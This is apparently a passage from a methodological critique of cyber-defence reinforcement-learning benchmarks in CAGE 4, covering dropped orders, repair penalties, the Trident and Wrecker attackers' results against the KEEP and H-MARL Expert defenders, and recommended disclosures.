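Many actions in CAGE 4 take several steps. If an agent is given a new action before it has finished the last one, the simulator drops the new action without an error message. The documentation tells agents to wait, but the observation it describes does not include whether an agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert get this information another way and wait correctly. A defender built from the documented observation would have to track the time itself.

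Dropped orders can make a defence team look weaker than it is. When Rice and colleagues first tested a supervisory rule that read the true state, it recovered 14.0% of the damage from Wrecker for H-MARL Expert and 48.7% for KEEP. But the simulator had carried out only 35.8% of the rule's orders to H-MARL Expert's agents, which were busy more often, compared with 60.5% for KEEP's. When the rule waited until each agent was free, it recovered 58.7% for H-MARL Expert and 67.3% for KEEP, so most of the apparent difference between the teams had come from how the rule delivered its orders.

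The same applies to attackers. An exploit takes four steps, and the stock attacker waits for it to finish. A learned attacker that did not wait would give orders that never take effect and might learn the wrong lessons from what follows. Masukawa and colleagues do not say whether their ordinary learned attacker waited. If it did not, this could help explain why it did much less damage than Trident in CAGE 4.

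### The charge for repairs

Each Restore order incurs a one-point penalty, even if the simulator drops the order. The README's reward tables omit this penalty. Against the stock attacker, KEEP issues 77.46 Restore orders per episode, and the penalties make up 41.4% of its loss. H-MARL Expert issues 37.20, and the penalties make up 27.3%. Restore penalties account for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between the two teams, so H-MARL Expert's lead is a poor measure of how well it protects users' work.

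When Rice and colleagues turned off the check that makes the agents wait, KEEP lost a further 99.6 points and H-MARL Expert a further 146.0. The penalty for dropped Restores accounted for all of H-MARL Expert's further loss, because in every episode the simulator carried out exactly the same actions with or without the check.

The charge also affects how large an attack appears. Wrecker hardly changed the number of repairs, so the damage in points is nearly the same with or without the charge. But the charge is a large part of each team's normal loss, and removing it makes the percentages much larger:

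| Team | Increase in loss under Wrecker | Increase without the repair charge |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 496% | About 850% |
| H-MARL Expert | 518% | About 710% |

With the charge, H-MARL Expert appears to suffer slightly more. Without it, KEEP does. The same caution applies to Trident's average of 628%.

### What Trident adds

KEEP lost almost twice as many points to Trident as to Wrecker, so Wrecker cannot explain all of the damage Trident did. Trident trained against each team separately and could therefore learn how each one behaves. KEEP lost 1.3 times as many points as H-MARL Expert did to Wrecker, but about 2.5 times as many to Trident. If Trident had only found a stronger version of Wrecker, it should probably have done more damage to H-MARL Expert too. The difference suggests that Trident found an attack to which KEEP is particularly vulnerable.

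The retrained copy of KEEP makes this less certain. Its normal score is close to the released version's, but copies with similar normal scores may respond differently to an attack. The training settings stored with the KEEP weights in Trident's repository also differ from those in the paper, and it is unclear whether those weights produced the published result. Running Wrecker against the retrained copy would show how much of the extra loss came from the copy.

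Wrecker is also only one attacker, with settings chosen by hand. KEEP's losses were still rising when the preference for controlled hosts reached 64%, so a stronger preference might do more damage. Strengthening it would eventually stop helping the attacker, because one that only returned to hosts it already controlled would never take new ones.

Trident's reward also does not show how much of the damage comes from flaws in the learned policy. The reward is the same whichever team the attacker faces, which encourages strategies that work against any defender, but training against one team also favours strategies that work best against that team. At least one of Trident's strategies prioritised controlled hosts, the same change that made Wrecker so damaging. Trident may therefore have found a generally strong strategy and then adapted it to KEEP.

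### What an attack paper should disclose

Rice and colleagues checked five tables of CAGE 4 results, including Trident's, and found that none gave enough information to compare its scores with those in other tables. They recommend disclosing:

- the exact weights and code version, and whether the defender is the released one or a retrained copy
- how the policy chooses its actions, the random seeds, the number of episodes and what the reported spread measures
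- the scenario and scoring rule
- the attacker
- whether action counts refer to orders given or actions carried out, with the number of Restores of each kind

*No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) avoids some of these problems by reporting how often attackers reach each stage of an intrusion. In 200 episodes against an H-MARL defender, one pair of learned attackers gained full control of a host in 76.5% and disrupted operations in 68.5%. The repair charge cannot affect these figures. But the study does not identify the exact defender weights, and the figures do not show whether another defender would have stopped the attack.

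A paper that claims to have found a weakness in a policy should therefore report how the same attacker does against other defenders, including a simple rule-based one and one that does nothing. It should give the damage in points as well as percentages. If it trains a separate attacker for each team, it should test every attacker against every team. For Trident's four CAGE 4 teams, this would take 16 pairings, and Masukawa and colleagues have published results for four. If an attacker did far more damage to its own target than to the other teams, and more than the attackers trained against those teams did to that target, that would be good evidence of a weakness specific to the target's policy.
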